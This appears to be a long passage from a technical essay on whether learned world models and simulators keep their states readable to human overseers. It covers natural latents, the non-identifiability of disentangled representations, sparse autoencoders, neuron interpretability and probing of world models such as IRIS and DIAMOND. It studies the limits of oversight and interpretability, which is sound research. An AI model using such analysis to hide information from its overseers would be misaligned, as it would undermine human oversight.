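The theorem allows small errors. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree, and the average uncertainty about one result given the other batch is 0.058 bits. Someone who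 knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

For a simulator, let $X_1$ be the robot's observations so far and $X_2$ its future observations under a given series of actions. Any adequate state satisfies mediation, because the past adds nothing to a forecast once the state is known. So any concept that can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone must be a function of the state, however small the state is. "The fourth cell is blocked" is such a concept if the robot has checked the fourth cell of the corridor and will check it again.

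This guarantees only that the concept is there. A function can be as hard to compute as the contents of an encrypted file are without the key, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, which is hard. The theorem also doesn't help with the motionless person, whom the robot's observations don't determine. In the online discussion of *Natural latents*, one participant noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. Wentworth warned in the same discussion that anyone who tries to apply these results directly to language models is probably confused.

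The exact conditions also rarely hold. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which $X_1$ is a fair coin toss and $X_2$ is a copy of it, except that one time in a hundred a fresh toss replaces the copy. The two variables share 0.955 bits of information, but no exact natural latent exists, because only a constant can be worked out with certainty from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. If the copy is instead wrong one time in ten, the two share 0.531 bits, but a latent that fully explains the link must carry at least 0.873 bits.

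The follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), shows where the difference goes. For any latent and any pair of observations,

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The left side is the sum of what each of two observers would still learn about the concept from the other's observation. The right side is the information the concept carries beyond what the two observations share, plus any part of the link between them that it fails to explain. For the unreliable copy and a latent that explains all of that link, the total is $0.873-0.531=0.342$ bits.

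The amount missing doesn't necessarily vanish as the observers collect more data. If Alice and Bob each roll the same loaded die many times, Bob's rolls double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias. That is worth half a bit however many rolls Alice already has. Noise therefore rules out the exact theorem, but the loss is small in practice. After 10,000 rolls Alice's estimate is already very precise, and half a bit would narrow its margin of error only by a factor of about 1.4, which an overseer who wants to know whether the die is loaded wouldn't notice.

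The assumption that both modellers make the same predictions is a more troubling weakness. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million bits. One agent believes that the output copies the input, and the other believes that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, and the second agent's is empty.

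Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair. If both agents construct their latents by resampling each variable given the others, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but their implications for the channel differ by only about 100 bits. Some readers doubted that a sensible agent would behave like this, since people who hold two incompatible theories tend to keep a separate set of concepts for each. Even so, the example shows that a learned simulator, which only approximates its environment, could come fairly close to people's predictions while dividing the world into quite different concepts.

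Eisenstat's theory, condensation, explains shared concepts differently. In it, a clerk at an information desk answers visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. The notebooks are organised to minimise how much text the clerk has to fetch, given that a visitor may ask several questions at once, rather than to minimise their total length. Material that several answers need, such as the differential equations behind both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, then goes into its own notebook. *Condensation and relevance* describes the result as information sorted into droplets, so that a small part of it is enough to answer a typical question. Eisenstat proves that two people who organise the same data well by this standard can approximately translate between their concepts.

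*A summary of condensation* applies the score to 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that generates all the points from one long vector does well only on questions about all of them together. A model with separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share does much better on small sets of points, because each variable can be estimated fairly well from a few points. These are also the variables a person would pick.

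In the ideal case, this organisation adds no text, because fetching every notebook takes no more text than the shortest possible code for all the answers. This again requires a redundancy condition, that each answer drawing on a shared notebook is enough on its own to reconstruct that notebook. The clerk may reply "I don't know" to any question that wasn't on the list when the notebooks were organised. If no question on the list was about people, even the best-organised notebooks can leave them out.

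### Which parts are proved

Only the premise about what a minimal state keeps is already a theorem, though the premise about what it omits becomes one once someone specifies the interface and the question. If two situations lead to the same forecasts for the agent but require different answers to the question, a minimal state can't distinguish them. Whether overseers' real questions depend on such differences is an empirical matter, and the answer will vary. A robot with good cameras in a well-lit room could observe most of what people would ask about the furniture, but much less about whether someone is in pain or what happens after it leaves.

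An unreadable encoding is mathematically possible, but only experiments can show which encodings trained networks use. When a code uses every available string, errors provably can't be detected from the encoded string alone, though a few extra bits or a saved log will usually make them detectable.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply that the smallest state is the least legible. A simulator could store all 59,049 configurations of the corridor under random numbers. An overseer who wanted to know which cells were blocked would find that far harder to read than ten bits for ten cells, although it would still contain information about the people. The argument fails completely if the agent could observe everything on the overseer's list and the state keeps those things in separate, recognisable parts. It is also weak for a simulator that stores much more than it needs to. It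 is strongest when a simulator under heavy pressure to be small has to predict only a few crude sensors, and the agent can hurt people those sensors don't distinguish from objects.

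## Whether human-meaningful factors can be separated out

The case against compression is much weaker if a state keeps the things an overseer asks about in separate, recognisable parts. Machine-learning researchers have spent years trying to get networks to learn such states, called disentangled representations, from raw data. Each coordinate in a disentangled representation tracks one factor of variation in the data, such as the colour of a wall or the position of a chair, so moving the chair changes only one number.

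An overseer who had worked out what each coordinate stands for could then read any state, much as an 82-bit key explained every pattern in the 20-cell corridor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) lists other benefits that researchers hope for. A disentangled representation should hold everything in the data in a compact form, help a system learn new tasks from fewer examples, and support questions about what would have happened if one factor had been different. The field has no agreed formal definition of disentanglement, but most definitions start from the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate.

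### The β-VAE

Most attempts build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, with some uncertainty about each, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the list. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the pair to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

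averaged over the training images. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's description of this particular image, $q(z\mid x)$, departs from a default description $p(z)$ that is the same for every image. The default usually treats the coordinates as independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger $\beta$ makes every departure more expensive.

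If the encoder gave every image the default description, the penalty would be zero, but the code would carry no information about the image. Averaged over all images, the penalty is at least the mutual information between image and code, so raising $\beta$ pushes the network to describe each image in fewer bits.

A simple case shows what the network gives up first. Suppose that each factor has a normal distribution and shifts the pixels in proportion to its value, and that the effects of different factors don't overlap. Let $w^2$ be the total variance that a factor causes in the pixels, and $s^2$ the variance of the noise that the decoder allows for in each pixel. The best code then spends

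$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{w^2}{\beta s^2}\ \text{bits}$$

on the factor if $w^2>\beta s^2$, and nothing otherwise. In a simulated kitchen, the brightness of the lights changes every pixel, so its $w^2$ might be 100 times the noise. The position of a small shard of glass changes only a few pixels, and its $w^2$ might be three times the noise. With $\beta=1$, the code spends 3.3 bits on the lights and 0.8 on the glass. With $\beta=4$, it spends 2.3 bits on the lights and none on the glass. The penalty ranks factors by how much they change the picture, which has little to do with how much an overseer cares about them.

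Researchers hoped that the penalty would also separate the factors, because the default description treats the coordinates as independent and many factors in the world are roughly independent. Later methods encourage independence more directly, and two of them penalise total correlation, which measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another.

### Why images alone can't settle the coordinates

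Locatello and colleagues proved that independence isn't enough. Suppose a simulated room varies in two ways, in how far a person stands from the robot ($z_1$) and in how bright the lights are ($z_2$). Measure each factor from its average, in standard deviations, and suppose that both are normally distributed and independent. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

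It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and these two numbers are again independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A second decoder could undo the rotation and then draw the picture exactly as the first one does. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no quantity of unlabelled images can favour one set of coordinates over the other.

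The rotated coordinates are much harder to interpret than the other set. If the person moves by one unit, both rotated coordinates change by 0.71. An overseer who sees that $\hat z_2$ is 1.4 can't tell whether the person is two units further away than usual or the lights are two units brighter.

The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many ways to transform the factors so that the distribution stays the same but practically every change in one factor alters all the new coordinates. One such transformation stretches each factor so that it becomes normally distributed, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. This works even for a uniform distribution, which a rotation alone would change because it has corners.

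The rotated coordinates together contain everything the originals did, so in the two-factor room the overseer is missing only the angle of rotation. The theorem also only rules out a method that works for every possible data source. A particular method may have inductive biases, or built-in tendencies towards certain solutions, that happen to suit a particular source. The usual β-VAE has one because its encoder represents the uncertainty in each coordinate separately. If the lights affect the pixels much more than the person does, the code records the lights more precisely. Mixing the two factors would then give the rotated coordinates correlated errors. The encoder can't represent these correlations, so the β-VAE is biased towards keeping the factors separate. If the person and the lights affect the pixels equally, this bias disappears.

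### The study of 12,600 models

To find out how often such biases help in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, each with ten coordinates. They trained one for every combination of six methods (the β-VAE and five relatives), seven collections of simple images whose true factors they knew, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (starting points for training). They then scored each model with six published measures of disentanglement.

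The choice of method explained on average only 37 per cent of the variation in a model's score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often outscored one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Someone who didn't know the true factors also had no reliable way to find the runs that happened to score well. Quantities that can be calculated without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues then took the settings that scored best on one collection of images and used them on another. When they also changed the measure, these settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9 per cent of trials.

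The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled. A stronger penalty made the coordinates less correlated when the researchers sampled them from the encoder's description, as in training. But people normally use the average of that description, and for most methods a stronger penalty made those averages more correlated.

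The models with higher scores also didn't reliably learn new tasks from fewer examples. The researchers compared accuracy after 100 labelled examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found no consistent advantage. They treat this result cautiously because few of their models were well disentangled. They also didn't test whether people find disentangled models easier to interpret, which is what an overseer would want to know. The networks and images were tiny by current standards, and later methods may do better, but the theorem applies to models of any size.

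### What restores the factors

A factor is identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as flipped signs or reordered coordinates. Several kinds of extra information can make a factor identifiable, and the two-factor room illustrates how each one works.

Labels are the most direct way to separate out the factors. Suppose a person labels one image "one unit further away than average, normal lighting", so its true factors are (1, 0), and the network's code for it is (0.71, 0.71). The code must have been rotated by 45 degrees, and a second label rules out a mirror image. With ten coordinates, there are 45 angles to determine, but ten exact labels on sufficiently different images would be enough. Real labels contain errors and real networks bend the coordinates, so one needs more labels, spread over the whole range of each factor. That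 may still be a tiny fraction of the number of training images.

Pairs of images can replace the labels. If two images show the same room and only the person has moved, the difference between their codes points along the direction that represents the person's position. Nobody has to record how far the person moved, or even that the person was what moved, as long as only one factor changed. After enough pairs, the differences lie along two perpendicular lines, which are the axes.

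An intervention can produce a pair of scenes that differ in only one factor. Waymo's engineers can set the traffic lights in their learned simulator, so in principle they could change one from red to green and see which part of the network's state changes. This is an advantage of simulators over recorded data, where several things usually change at once. But it only helps with things the engineers can set.

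Knowledge of how things change over time can also be enough. Suppose the person walks slowly, so that the distance in one frame has a correlation of 0.9 with the distance in the next, while the lights flicker and their correlation is only 0.1. The lights and the person still have nothing to do with each other. For the true factors and the rotated ones, the correlations between one frame and the next are

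$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the rotated version, each coordinate helps predict the other. Only the true factors make the off-diagonal entries zero, so a program can find them by trying different angles. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, every angle would give zeros and the method would fail. Locatello and colleagues considered time series especially promising because patterns over time can help identify the factors. A designer who knows the equations of motion can make further assumptions, and physically interpretable world models are an attempt to do that.

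Pairs and time series separate the factors but don't name them. Someone still has to look at a few images to see that the first coordinate is the person's distance. None of these aids can find a factor that doesn't affect the data, such as the difference between the sack and the person in the warehouse.

More recent results fit this pattern. Riechers and colleagues (2025) knew the ideal beliefs in advance, so they in effect had a label for every input. The guarantee for natural latents depends on the redundancy condition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for individual units of language models that respond to harmful text. The units they picked without labelled examples generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

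Training a simulator to predict well, or to do so with a small state, therefore doesn't select the factors that people think in. Selecting them requires either supervision or making assumptions that might be wrong. An overseer with a fixed list of a few dozen questions could need only a few hundred labelled scenes per question.

### When short descriptions are readable

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, object that the β-VAE assumes a small number of independent factors, while real data involve far too many concepts to give each its own coordinate. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a sum of features, avoids this problem by using a very large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually train it to use as few active features as possible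 because they expect a short list to be easier to understand.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising the length of the whole description instead. They imagine sending a network's activity to a friend in two parts. The first part lists the active features and their values for each input, and the second is the decoder, which turns those lists back into approximate activity. The friend needs the decoder only once, so with enough data nearly all the cost comes from the lists. If $L_0$ features are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, a list takes at most about

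$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits},$$

since one has to say which features are active as well as how strongly. Making the lists shorter usually requires a bigger dictionary, which makes each entry more expensive to specify. There is a best size somewhere in between.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model that reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words). They compare a real sparse autoencoder with two extremes. One sends the raw activity of all 768 units, and the other has a separate dictionary entry for every possible 128-token text.

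| Description of the activity at one token | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activity | 768 | Not needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for each possible text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

They give 13,993 bits for the last case, apparently because they multiplied the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for the dictionary entry. Their formula adds them, which gives 2,006. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also has an unfair advantage, as they acknowledge, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activity, while the other two capture all of it.

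Anyone who already has a copy of GPT-2 could give a far shorter description than all three by sending the text itself. The text takes at most 16 bits per token, and running the model on it reproduces the activity exactly, but the text doesn't explain any of that activity.

Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this outcome with a further requirement, independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several active features must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, too many for a reader to learn how each pair interacts.

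The same requirement explains why the shortest list isn't always the best one. Suppose that 30 per cent of pictures contain something red, 30 per cent contain a cup, and the two are independent. A dictionary could have one feature for "red" and another for "cup", or it could have three features that never occur together: "red without a cup", "cup without red" and "both". The three-feature dictionary is sparser, with an average of 0.51 active features per picture instead of 0.60. But if each feature is encoded separately, it takes 1.92 bits per picture instead of 1.76. Someone using it to look for cups would also have to check two features instead of one. If red and cups nearly always went together, appearing together in 27 per cent of pictures, the three-feature dictionary would take only 1.23 bits and would be the better choice.

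Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest arranging features in a hierarchy, so that the code includes "bird" only if "animal" is active. The saving can be small. If 20 per cent of pictures show an animal and 5 per cent show a bird, the hierarchy takes 0.88 bits per picture, compared with 0.90 for two unrelated features.

The researchers tested the approach on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by training sparse autoencoders of different sizes to the same accuracy. Small autoencoders with many active features learned dots and fragments of digits, while large ones with few active features nearly memorised whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes, which several digits could share. A person might have chosen similar features, and the autoencoder found them without labels. But MNIST is a single, very simple data set,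 and the evidence that the features are readable is that they look sensible to the researchers, who didn't measure whether the features helped anyone to answer questions.

### Why this doesn't rescue the smallest state

In the red-cup example, you can work out either dictionary from the other, so they contain the same information. A code that treats all the features jointly needs 1.76 bits per picture with either dictionary. The three-feature dictionary takes more bits only if each feature is encoded separately, because such a code can't exploit the fact that the three never occur together. Minimising size alone would therefore give no reason to prefer "red" and "cup". The only reason to prefer them is the requirement that the parts be separable, which a simulator's smallest state doesn't have to meet.

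Being able to encode factors separately doesn't always show which ones are meaningful to humans. The rotated coordinates of the two-factor room are as independent as the originals, so encoding them one at a time takes the same number of bits. Sparse autoencoders get further because they rely on further assumptions, that features simply add together and that most of them are off most of the time. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that independent sources can be recovered from a simple additive mixture, provided they aren't normally distributed. The MNIST strokes therefore don't contradict Locatello's theorem, because the researchers relied on additional assumptions to find them.

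The size of a simulator's state and the size of a sparse autoencoder's lists also cover different things. The state includes only what the simulator has to store between steps. Reading the autoencoder's lists also requires its dictionary and a description of what each direction in the dictionary means. For GPT-2, the dictionary contains 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it posits, its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They point out that the three may rank explanations differently. For example, the explanation "run GPT-2 on this text" does very well on the third measure.

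Zhang and Liu make the stronger claim that a network which reaches its minimum description length will form explainable representations without labels. They design a VAE in which every coordinate is either zero or clearly active, and argue that the shortest description uses as few combinations of active coordinates as possible. Each combination would then stand for one class of data. The paper contains no experiments, and its argument depends on assumptions about how well such networks generalise. The representations are also explainable only in a limited sense, because a coordinate has no meaning on its own. An overseer would have to learn each combination separately, which is practical for ten kinds of digit but not for rooms with many objects.

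Sparse autoencoders still have the problems that a better measure of size was supposed to reduce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, lists among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders feature splitting, duplicate features, and features that differ from one random seed to the next. The differences between seeds resemble what Locatello and colleagues found for the β-VAE. An overseer who has learned to read one simulator's features may have to start again after the developers retrain it.

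### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, compression itself would make such a network hard to read.

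In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original examples. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of these have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. That leaves 2 to 4 per cent that nobody yet understands. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

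Cammarata retrained the image network InceptionV1 with several newer design features. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 per cent were after retraining. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had a neuron for each kind.

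If simulators behave in the same way, a state under pressure to compress would stay readable but become less specific. An overseer might find a clear neuron for "obstacle" but none for "person". This would be easier to work with than a scrambled code because the overseer could see that the distinction was missing, but they still couldn't tell from the state whether an obstacle was a person.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether one includes weak activations, which tend to bring in looser associations. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements of a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied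 raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a password-cracking program and to one of the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Without the output, its two triggers look like an arbitrary mixture. Judged by what they add to the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

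That figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so a neuron that does two jobs at different times would pass. An overseer who sees that the "John" neuron is active learns that the model is about to use the name, but not which John the name refers to. Shone and Dunlap read the contributions with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it may miss contributions that have no word. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

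These findings are consistent with the theorem about rotations because the network's design supplies an inductive bias that makes the neurons natural axes. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single number, so rotating a layer of neurons would change what the network computes. The lists of numbers passed between layers have no such function acting on each coordinate, so their axes are closer to arbitrary. This suggests that in a learned simulator, the neurons that update the state may be easier to read than the coordinates of the state itself, but these studies examined language and image models and didn't test this.

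Clean neurons may also be too numerous to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active to limit the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, an overseer would need 79 hours to read those for a single token.

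Software can do most of that reading. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that would activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. A stricter test replaced the neuron's activity with activity predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, and only in the range where the neuron is strongly active.

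A second reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) by testingthewaters, concerns the choice of text. Researchers originally hoped that studying a network's internals would help them anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. A neuron that has one clear function in ordinary text may do something else in an unusual situation, and safety tests are full of such situations. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90 per cent figure with a labelling study, which would be most useful to an overseer if its examples included the rare and dangerous cases that simulators are built to stage.

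## What the states of learned world models contain

The neuron studies examined language and image models. A learned simulator also carries a state from step to step, and no engineer decides what each number in it means. An encoder network turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts how the list changes after each action. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as a state that makes future outcomes predictable, rather than one that merely reproduces what the camera saw. The state's contents therefore depend on which outcomes developers train the model to predict.

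### Three training targets

The most direct target is the next observation. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) trains a model called IRIS to compress each image of a video game into a few symbols and to redraw the image from them. A transformer then learns to predict the symbols of the next frame. The state has to hold whatever is needed to redraw the image, but small objects are the easiest to lose, as with the β-VAE. IRIS also has to fill in what the image doesn't show. Given the opening frame of a martial-arts game, in which the player stands alone, it produces different opponents on each run.

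The second target is a learned representation of the next observation. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The model predicts the numbers its own encoder would assign to the next image, so it can ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the flutter of leaves. But an encoder that gave every image the same numbers would make prediction trivial. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the usual objective as

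$$\min_{h,\hat f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\hat f\big(h(x_{\le t},a_{<t}),a_t\big)-h(x_{\le t+1},a_{<t+1})\big\|^2\Big]+\lambda\,\Omega(h,\hat f).$$

Here $x$ is the observations, $h$ is the encoder, $\hat f$ predicts the next state, and $\Omega$ is whatever extra signal prevents this collapse.

The third target is reward and value, as in MuZero, whose state can omit visible features of the environment. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) mapped the states of such a model on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Low-value states were on one side of the map and high-value states on the other, whereas the two are often neighbours on a plot of the car's position and speed. The model had therefore rearranged them, but this doesn't prove that it had discarded position and speed. It may have grouped states by how easily the car gets from one to another, and in MountainCar,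 states grouped this way also have similar values.

A robot that earns its reward by filling a teacup might work in a kitchen where a television is on and a tea towel lies beside the hob:

| What the model learns to predict | Television | Tea towel | What an overseer can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next image | Stays, because it fills many pixels | Stays if it fills enough pixels | Predicted images |
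| A learned representation of the next image | The programme can go, because it is hard to predict | Probably stays, because it is easy to predict | Lists of numbers |
| Rewards and values | Can go | Can go unless it affects the reward | Predicted rewards and lists of numbers |

A hob that is hot but looks cold is missing from all three states, unless earlier images gave it away.

An overseer can add a decoder to a model that doesn't produce images. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) did this for five games, turning MuZero's hidden states back into boards and screens. The decoder was part of the model during training, so the researchers also trained a version without one to check whether the decoder affected playing strength. The decoder may also have changed the hidden states, in which case an ordinary MuZero would be harder to read. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of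 World Models*, argue that the training loss should stay grounded in observation data. That grounding would also help overseers, who can compare a predicted image with a real one.

The best evidence that the prediction target matters comes from *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), which trained JEPA models that differed in one design choice at a time. The simulated environment had several kinds of sensor, and hidden physical properties that changed between episodes. Which sensor readings a model had to predict affected which of these properties could be recovered from a weighted sum of the values in its state.

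### Reading two Atari games

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) looked for the variables of two Atari games, Pong and the brick-breaking game Breakout, inside IRIS and DIAMOND. DIAMOND is a simulator that generates each frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Atari games store their variables in memory, so Zhang could look up the true positions and scores for 10,000 frames of each game. Zhang trained probes on the networks' activity and tested them on frames not used in training.

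The results are values of $R^2$. A score of 1 means that the probe is always right, 0 that it does no better than guessing the average, and a negative score that it does worse. For Breakout, the best weighted-sum probes scored:

| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
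| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about what the simulators learned, because a weighted sum of raw pixels does just as well. The ball gives stronger evidence, because no weighted sum of pixels located it, though a person can see it at a glance. The networks had therefore done part of the computation needed to locate it. Probes made of small neural networks raised the $R^2$ for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 for both simulators. They barely improved the result for its vertical position, where an $R^2$ of 0.58 leaves a typical error about 65 per cent as large as that of always guessing the average height. In Pong, which has fewer objects, weighted sums of the networks' activations located the ball with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

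To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted its activity along the directions the probes had found and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger shifts caused larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the variables, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because pushing a network's activity further in almost any direction tends to change its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change, so the test can't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

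How much an auditor can read from a network also depends on the layer they examine. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that an object's speed was readable from the earliest layers of video models, while its direction became readable only about halfway through. Physical variables were easiest to read in the middle layers and harder towards the output. An auditor with access only to the last layer could therefore underestimate what the model represents.

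### Correct now, wrong later

A probe reads the state at one moment, but a simulator must also correctly predict how that state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this ability on three deliberately simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with an arm. They trained three models that together cover all the training targets described above. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and predicts rewards, TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWM is a JEPA model that uses no rewards.

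Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran each model forward on a recorded series of actions without giving it new observations. They then compared the state it reached with the state its encoder assigned to the actual observations. They conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. Models given images did worse than models given the true positions and velocities, partly because the image-based models estimated velocity poorly.

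High rewards often hid inaccurate state predictions. With image input, TD-MPC2 could control the pendulum and the cart even though its predicted states soon became almost unrelated to the real ones. Performance on both tasks dropped sharply when the researchers removed the parts that predict rewards, estimate values and choose actions, and planned with the predicted states alone.

Accurate probe readings can hide errors in a world model's predictions. In one demonstration, researchers gave a planner the exact state of a cart and pole and added noise only to the predicted transitions. Probes still read every variable perfectly, but the predictions and the reward got worse. An overseer of such a simulator could correctly read where everything is at the start of a test and still be misled about what would happen next.

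*What Can Latent World Models Know?* found that a probe could extract a physical property that the model's forecasts ignored, and that the forecasts could also depend on a property that no weighted sum of the state's values could extract. The second case is more dangerous for an overseer, who might conclude that the model doesn't represent the property at all.

A probe may also succeed by reading something that merely correlates with the answer. If a robot always closes its gripper near the end of a task, a variable that records only progress through the task will seem to record the gripper's state. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026) propose a check for this in *Beyond Prediction Gain*. They credit a learned variable with information about the robot's action only if it improves predictions more than the robot's current physical state does, both alone and combined with a decoy such as progress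 through the episode. Testing a probe for hazards would require similar decoys.

### Video models and eight symbols

V-JEPA 2, a large JEPA model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, is a harder case because nobody has a list of the true variables behind its training data. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) uses the term "representational opacity" to mean that the encoder has learned physical structure that researchers can't inspect directly. Liu converts the model's state vectors into symbols. A small program learns eight reference vectors from the data and replaces each state vector with the number of the nearest one. The encoder stays fixed, so Liu argues that any pattern in the symbols must come from the encoder.

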